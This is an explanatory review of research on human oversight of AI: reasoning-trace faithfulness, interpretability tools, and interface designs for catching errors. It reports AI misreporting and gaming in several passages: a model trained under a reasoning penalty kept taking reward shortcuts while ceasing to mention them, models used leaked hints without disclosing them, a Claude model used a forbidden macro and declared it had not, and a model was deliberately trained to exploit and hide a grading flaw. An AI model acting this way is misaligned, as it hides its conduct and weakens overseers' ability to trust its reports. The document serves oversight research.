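In more than half of the cases, the reasoning trace contained a clue that a person who saw only the answer would have missed. The share of such cases differed greatly between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint-related word.

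Where the relevant words appeared also depended on the type of hint. When models followed a professor's opinion, the words were in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases. When models followed information they were told was leaked or stolen, the words were only in the trace in 62.7% of cases. The answers therefore usually left out the use of leaked information, which an overseer would particularly want to know about.

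The true gap may be smaller than these figures indicate. The software also counted common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", and a trace of several thousand words is more likely than a short answer to contain one by coincidence. A hint can also appear in a trace without any acknowledgment that it affected the answer.

Researchers can test the link between trace and answer more directly by editing the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) added a sentence to the trace with an instruction to leave an expected item out of the answer. One such instruction was to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning changed the outputs, but the models did not disclose it. A trace can therefore cause an answer even when the model, asked later to justify that answer, gives a different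 reason.

### When training penalises the reasoning

A developer might try to make a model behave better by penalising bad intentions in its written reasoning, but the model may learn to stop writing them down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied such a penalty. The model could earn rewards through shortcuts (solutions that score well without doing the task as intended), and the penalty applied when its reasoning discussed them.

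Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise applied to the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number taken silently would have grown from about 11 to 46. An overseer who read only the traces would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

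The run was small and Google did not use it for any production model, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But in a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The lesson also applies to products that show reasoning to users. A company might want to train its model to write traces that look professional, without embarrassing guesses or changes of mind. Such training could remove the passages that would make a careful reader suspicious. The company can avoid this pressure by leaving the raw trace alone and showing a separate summary, but then the user depends on the summary.

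Future traces may also show less of the model's computation. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays press reports, OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth to work partly outside the usual sequential reasoning. Even the complete written trace would not show that work.

### Whether reading the trace helps people catch errors

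Palod and colleagues tested how people judge AI answers they cannot easily check. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each one eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

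The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either DeepSeek-R1's raw trace, a summary of the trace, a justification of the answer, or a two-sided explanation. For the two-sided explanations, a model wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect.

The paper gives each group's accuracy and its recall, which here is the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught. So

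wrong answers caught = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted

For the raw traces, this is 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8%. The table gives this calculation for each group, along with the sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) derived from the results.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
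| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Justification | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Raw trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read traces were as accurate as people who read two-sided explanations, and their sensitivity was slightly higher. Compared with people who saw only the answer, trace readers accepted many more right answers and caught about as many wrong ones (45% against 47%). If the traces had merely persuaded these readers, they would have accepted more wrong answers too. The paper concludes that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but its data do not support this conclusion about traces.

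The paper also claims that traces increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, false trust was lower with traces (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%). Palod and colleagues say the figure for the answer alone was high because participants knew too little to judge without help, which may be true but implies that the traces helped.

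The conclusion is more convincing if the goal is to catch errors. Traces did not help people catch more wrong answers. Two-sided explanations may have, but they also led people to reject more correct answers. If an overseer who behaved like these participants saw 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, two-sided explanations would help them catch about 53 errors instead of 45. They would also raise about 291 false alarms instead of 216, or roughly nine extra false alarms for each extra error caught.

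The false alarms arise partly because a model can always write a case against an answer. For a correct solution to an integral, the two-sided explanation included a warning that someone might misapply a rule or forget a factor of one half, though the solution contained neither error. Such a warning shows readers what to check, but those who can't do the check may just become more doubtful.

All of these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Chance could shift a group's rate by about ten percentage points in either direction, and more if some people were generally more suspicious than others. The main results also lack significance tests. The participants were not experts, the AI was wrong far more often than most products would be, and all the traces came from one model. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether a trace or a two-sided explanation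 is better for professionals.

Participants said the trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, the lowest figure for any type of explanation. Justifications scored highest, at 83.0%, although they had no connection to how the AI reached its answer. The published rates imply that participants caught about 16% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and about 78% when they did not. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. Still, the pattern suggests that people are most likely to accept a wrong answer when its trace is easy to follow.

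### The layout of the reasoning

People might find errors more easily if the reasoning steps were better organised. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting reasoning, all generated by GPT-5. Each of the 50 participants saw all six formats for one problem, which was either school arithmetic, a question that combined facts from several passages, or a logic puzzle. The researchers had inserted an error in some of them, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants had to pick the step with the error or say that there was none.

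| Format | Chose it as their favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Located the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan followed by its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
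| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, led to more false alarms than plain steps and made errors harder to locate. One possible reason is that a plan adds text with no calculation to check. A step can also look wrong simply because it departs from the plan.

Lim and colleagues conclude that what people prefer differs from what helps them verify an answer. This holds for the overall favourite, but participants judged the formats more accurately when asked about specific tasks. Plain steps got the most votes for making errors easy to detect, and the series of smaller questions got the most for making them easy to locate. The smaller questions did come second on the latter measure. Designers may therefore get a better answer by asking users which format helps them find mistakes than by asking which one they like.

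The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% rest on very few judgments. They would fit 2 and 5 false alarms out of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in locating errors is too large to dismiss as chance, but the researchers inserted errors into only six examples of plain steps and six of the plan format. If the errors in the plan format happened to be subtler, that might explain the gap instead of the format itself. All the participants came from classes at one university, and the researchers asked them to look for errors, which ordinary readers may not do.

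In this study, people located 95.5% of the errors in plain steps, but in Palod and colleagues' experiment, people shown the traces caught only 45% of wrong answers. The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the difference, since most adults can check school arithmetic but few can check an integration they never learned to do. The inserted errors were also isolated mistakes in otherwise sound reasoning, whereas later steps may build on a model's own mistake and make it look consistent.

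### Helpful without being faithful, and the reverse

Suppose a model recommends 140 mg of a drug for a patient who weighs 70 kg. Its reasoning gives the dose as 2 mg per kilogram and multiplies that by the patient's weight. The model might have recalled "140 mg" from a similar case and written the multiplication only because users expect one. The reasoning would then be unfaithful, but a doctor could still look up the dose per kilogram, check the patient's weight and repeat the multiplication. If all three are correct, the answer is correct regardless of how the model found it.

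The same is true of a mathematical proof, and perhaps of ChatGPT-5's arguments about the law-school admission questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. Once the reader has checked the steps, they are enough to establish the answer.

A faithful trace can fail a reader, for example when the model relies on a false belief and reports it accurately. If a model wrongly assumes that patients under 65 do not need a second scan, and its trace includes that rule, the trace is faithful. A radiologist who knows the current guideline will spot the mistake, but a junior doctor who does not know it will see only a clear argument. Making the trace more faithful would not help the junior doctor, who lacks the knowledge to catch the error.

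The important sentence may also be hard to find. A trace can run to thousands of words, and many participants in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues barely looked at explanations that were much shorter. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion once, halfway through, would pass a hint test even though most readers would miss the mention. A summary would help only if it kept that sentence.

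Some errors are omissions, which users cannot find by looking for a wrong step in the model's reasoning. For example, if a model overlooks a line about blood thinners in a patient's notes, its reasoning trace may still contain only true statements and sound inferences.

Faithfulness matters more when the reader cannot check the answer. The radiologist who suggested an old bleed would have good reason to discount the model's agreement if the trace mentioned that suggestion. If the trace described only features of the scan, the radiologist would not see that reason, even if every feature was really there. Hint tests measure this kind of omission, so a low acknowledgment rate is a bigger problem for opinions and predictions than for calculations.

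Traces can also be useful across many cases when no single one is reliable. Young cites researchers who argue that unfaithful reasoning can still be informative for monitoring if its content tends to correlate with the behaviour of concern. At the start of Google's training run, the model made some mention of 88.8% of its shortcuts in its traces, so a monitor that searched the traces could have found most of them. By the end, after the penalty, such a monitor could have found at most 63.6%.

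For some tasks, developers can make the reasoning faithful by design. In Faithful CoT, a method Young describes, a language model translates the question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. Readers can therefore inspect the actual basis of the answer. The method works only for questions that a program can express, which include calculating a dose from a patient's weight but not deciding whether a faint shadow on a scan is blood. The translation may also be wrong, for example if the program uses the patient's weight from last year's notes.

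## Readings of a model's internal activity

Researchers can examine the computation behind a model's text as well as its reasoning trace, which contains only what the model writes down. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations, which determine what the model writes next. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers. Nobody can read these directly, so researchers have built tools that turn them into labels, diagrams or sentences.

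Such readings can be unfaithful too, because activations can contain information the model does not use in its answer. Researchers usually test a reading by changing the activity it describes and checking whether the output changes as expected.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether one property is present:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The x values are activations, the w values are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the sum to a probability. The overseer sees a label and a percentage.

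In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to find out what Llama 2 Chat had inferred about its users. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a known age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activations at the sentence's last word.

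They then tested whether the inferences affected the model's answers. For each characteristic, they asked the model 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once with its activations shifted towards one group, such as male, and once towards the opposite group, such as female. The researchers counted the shift as successful if GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which group. They also tried a second set of probes, trained on the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers.

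| | Accuracy of the original probes | Successful interventions, original probes | Successful interventions, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 97% |

The second set of probes was slightly less accurate at reading the characteristics but better at changing the answers. A probe's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to how closely it matches what drives the model's output.

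Some effects would be hard for a user to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Probes need very little computation, so they can run while a model works. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports probes that detect in real time when a model is taking shortcuts to score well. But a probe detects only the property it was trained to detect.

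### Features and the paths between them

A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one well-known image network. Many researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of features:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each a is its current strength. Training keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any given text so that each feature is more likely to represent a single concept. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it. Since there can be millions of features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write the labels and score their quality.

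*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a related method that used 30 million features. One prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead. Decreased appetite is a common symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, which the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

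The researchers also drew diagrams called attribution graphs, which show how features activate one another. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

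Tracing can also show how a false answer arises. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name activated the familiarity features even though the model could not name a correct paper. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features, the model declined to answer.

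In another case, the traced computation contradicted the model's description of its own method. Lindsey and colleagues asked for 36 + 59, and the model answered 95. It had used two parallel paths:

- **Rough size:** one path estimated that the total was somewhere near 92.
- **Last digit:** the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Only one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5, so a rough total and an exact last digit are enough to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation is plausible and lets a reader check the sum, but it is unfaithful to how the model computed the answer. The model wrote it after answering, so the example does not show that steps written before an answer are equally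 unfaithful.

Attribution graphs have serious limits. They describe a simplified replacement for the model, with error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. Even a readable graph may not show why the model gave its answer. In a case of possible heart failure, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish between two diagnoses. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had chosen the question for that reason.

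Some researchers doubt that a second network is necessary. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence of tangled neurons and that people can now understand most neurons directly, even in very large models. If so, researchers could avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces, but someone would still have to interpret the neurons.

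### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead of labels or graphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training reduces the error

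error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original list of numbers and ĥ is the recreated one. After training, the recreated activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can recreate the activation, so it does not directly reward truth.

The descriptions can reveal something that is missing from the model's output. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and included a line in its script declaring that it had not. The model wrote nothing about why, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader.

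The researchers tested the descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description at the end of the first line indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more convincing. Opus 4.6 had been giving even numbers when a user asked for an odd one, because its instructions indicated a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

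The descriptions also contain many false claims. For the couplet, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. An overseer can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but cannot verify a claim about the model's plans that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They look for such patterns and confirm important findings with other methods.

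Describing a model's activations in text takes time and computation. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing the activation at every token of a 400-token answer would produce about 200,000 tokens of text.

An overseer with a specific concern might prefer to ask a question. *LatentQA* describes a decoder that answers open-ended questions about a model's activations. However, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar decoders, rewording a question changed the decoders' scores by up to ten percentage points. A question can also suggest its own answer, like the radiologist's question about an old bleed.

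### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted in the past year from seeking a full understanding of how neural networks work to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and tools that do this are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

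One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Overseers may therefore need internal readings more, whether or not the tools are ready.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

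### What specialists can do

Specialists at an AI developer can access a model's activations, take time to compare several methods, and retrain the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

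Anthropic has also tested whether the descriptions help auditors investigate a model. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favoured chocolate. To succeed, an auditor had to discover the motive behind such habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time without the descriptions, even when they had other interpretability tools.

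This is a large relative improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. The auditors were AI agents, so the result does not show how much human specialists would benefit. Sparse features did not reliably help the agents. The descriptions helped them connect an odd habit to its cause, but not find significantly more odd habits. That help is more useful to a developer repairing a model than to someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

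### What ordinary users can do

Chen and colleagues used their probes to build TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard beside the conversation. The dashboard showed the model's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. Users could also fix an estimate at a value they chose and have the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They tried an ordinary chatbot, the dashboard alone, and the dashboard with controls. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

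Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers, often by changing one of the chatbot's estimates of them and comparing the results. One had asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, but the chatbot planned only eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. A woman found that she got better answers when she set her gender to male.

A reading could be wrong about the user and still accurately reflect the model's internal state. The dashboard classified one man as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses to him. He learned from the error why the advice was unsuitable, and he could correct the classification.

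Participants wanted to keep seeing the estimates (an average rating of 6.11 out of 7), although five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had identified them. Trust based on this could mislead an overseer, since a chatbot can correctly infer a patient's age and still recommend the wrong dose.

The study shows that people without training in interpretability can use a simple reading to find some kinds of bias, especially if they can change the reading and see what happens. It did not measure whether people caught more wrong answers. The tasks had no single right answer, and 16 of the 19 participants were students or researchers.

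More recent tools are also open to the public. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts a demonstration of natural language autoencoders. It also hosts a demonstration of a tool that displays the concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Both tools work on open models, and to use them well, a person must judge which parts of a noisy reading to believe. A radiologist using a commercial product would again depend on the provider.

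A provider could give reviewers a simple alert based on a probe. Suppose the probe flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, it would flag 16 of those and 49 correct ones, so only about one alert in four would indicate a real error. The reviewer would still have to check each flagged output and find the right answer. The other four wrong outputs would carry no alert, and a reviewer who relied on the alerts would probably miss them.

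## Interface designs meant to make people check

In the experiments described so far, many people barely looked at explanations or never opened a source. Designers have therefore tried changing when people see the AI's answer, which parts stand out, and which answers people see. Most of these designs take extra time, and some help people catch errors mainly by making them more doubtful of the AI's answers in general, including correct ones.

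### Judging before the AI answers

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick, intuitive judgment so that a person has to think a case through. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs in medicine and aviation are early examples, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In work with AI, the usual version has people give their own judgment before they see the AI's.

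Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs with 199 people online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with few. A simulated AI suggested swaps with explanations. In a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others had one of three forcing designs:

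- They decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The last column is calculated here from the other two, given that the AI was right three quarters of the time.

| Support | AI wrong | All cases | AI right (calculated) |
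|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% | 40% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% | 72% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% | 67% |

Forcing designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, and more than tripled the share they corrected. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people still gave far fewer correct answers with forcing than people who worked without AI.

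The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Participants found them more complex than designs that showed the suggestion immediately, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The forcing designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

The benefit does not always carry over to professional judgments. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People cannot check whether a patient will become violent the way they can look again at a photograph of a meal.

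*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. According to Neely's summary in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly.

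Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The physicians therefore corrected more than half of the AI's errors, but most did not report that the system was failing.

With 48 participants, the 13-point gap could be due to chance, so the trial does not show that judging first does harm. The trial also tested only one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems would. Even so, it gives hospitals little reason to rely on judging first as their main safeguard.

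### Highlighting doubtful words and claims

Highlighting is meant to direct a reader's attention to the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. Designers can choose those parts using the probability the model assigned to each word as it generated the answer.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to compare cars using a search tool based on GPT-3. For some of them, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On two routine comparisons, where the tool was mostly right, accuracy was high with or without highlighting. On a third, where the tool's first answer often contained a mistake, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who also saw high-probability measurements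 in green.

The highlights worked by prompting people to search again, which took more time. But the researchers had set up the tool so that its mistakes were low-confidence and a second search returned the right figures. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a good warning, but it doesn't show how often a real system would give one.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found weaker results. 400 people answered law-school admission questions alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right half the time. One group saw uncertain words highlighted, another saw a reminder to verify the advice, and a third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

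The table covers cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are calculated here from the published rates.

| Added to the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
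| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting made people reject more wrong advice, but they also appeared to reject more correct advice. It mainly shifted their criterion for rejecting advice, making them more suspicious. It also made the advice seem less accurate and less helpful, and people took longer to read it. Everyone in the experiment made their own judgment before seeing the advice, but people with no further help still followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their judgment.

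The simple reminder did best, but this result is based on only two questions. In a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, the reminder did not significantly improve appropriate reliance. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears on every answer.

Word probabilities are a rough guide to errors because a model can be unsure how to phrase a true statement. Another approach is to compare each claim with its source. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to flag sentences that were contradicted or unsupported by a set of fictional company documents. Twelve people then used the AI's answers and the documents to complete quizzes, with a five-minute limit for each answer.

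| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with written explanations | 86.9% |

All the highlighted versions improved accuracy, but adding explanations brought no further measured gain. People ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, although they opened the source documents about 9 times per 20 answers with it, compared with 12 when they saw separate colours alone. This drop would fit the earlier finding that explanations can replace independent checking, but the evidence for it is weak.

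The detector in this experiment was unusually accurate, flagging all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 supported ones. When the researchers reversed its labels for some answers, people scored 78.6% on those answers and 90.0% on answers with normal labels. The two sets contained different questions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual claims, warns that errors the method misses are particularly dangerous because readers may assume that text without highlights has passed a check. Methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers report the least uncertainty when a model repeats the same false claim every time.

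### Putting the evidence beside the claim

An interface can also show the relevant passage next to a claim, so the reader doesn't have to open the source and search it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared such passages with explanations by ChatGPT. Eighty people in five groups judged whether claims were true. The claims were hard to judge because their writers had tried to fool readers.

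One group saw ten Wikipedia passages like those a search engine might return. Another saw ChatGPT's verdict on the claim with a short explanation based on those passages, and a third saw both. A fourth group saw a contrastive explanation, which gave ChatGPT-generated arguments both for and against the claim.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when its verdict was wrong |
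|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People were about equally accurate overall with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), but when ChatGPT was wrong, they were much less accurate with explanations. Adding the passages to the explanation did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and only one minute with explanations.

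Whether passages or explanations are better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims in the test set. At that rate, leaving aside the extra time, passages are better if following a wrong verdict is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

A larger study at Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), had broadly similar results. The researchers built an AI that fact-checks sentences from Gemini, Google's language model. It searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of its output to people judging the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident.

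Search results with selected quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

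Of nine designs, only the one that showed quotations alone significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = .023). With so many comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. In a second run, 264 people reached 75.1%, which supports the finding, although some of them had practised in earlier rounds.

People may gain more from searching for evidence themselves than from being shown it. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people rate answers that were correct, slightly wrong or very wrong. Compared with people given no search results, those who saw three Google results beside each answer and those who had to run a search both rated wrong answers as less accurate. Only those who searched also rated correct answers as more accurate. The experiment required them to search and upload a screenshot, so it does not show how many would search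 by choice.

### Opposing arguments and written critiques

A contrastive explanation withholds the verdict, so the reader cannot simply accept it. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, contrastive explanations raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's ordinary verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. At ChatGPT's error rate, they are worth using only if following a wrong verdict is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Readers were also no more accurate with contrastive explanations than when they were shown passages.

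The weakness of showing people arguments for and against a claim is that the model can argue for a falsehood. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT correctly placed him fifth when arguing against the claim, but cited Wikipedia for third place when arguing for it. Readers without the source passages had to choose between two confident statements. In 42% of the reasons people gave for their decisions, they compared how convincing the two sides were, which favours plausibility over evidence.

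Jain and colleagues also showed people two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts. This didn't help people when the checker's usual verdict was right or harm them when it was wrong. Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations, which may have helped people catch errors but also caused more false alarms.

A critique makes only the case against an output, usually by pointing to specific faults. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes using critiques to help people judge AI outputs that are hard to evaluate. It warns that people might always defer to the assistant if its explanation is persuasive.

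OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. They also note that a critic that points out more problems may make up more of them. One advantage of critiques of code is that a programmer can run the code to see whether an alleged bug is real.

### Training people on the system's errors

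Training could teach people which outputs to check more closely. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its predictions. Before the main task, some practised on eight reviews by correcting the highlights and saying whether the AI's prediction was right, and they received feedback.

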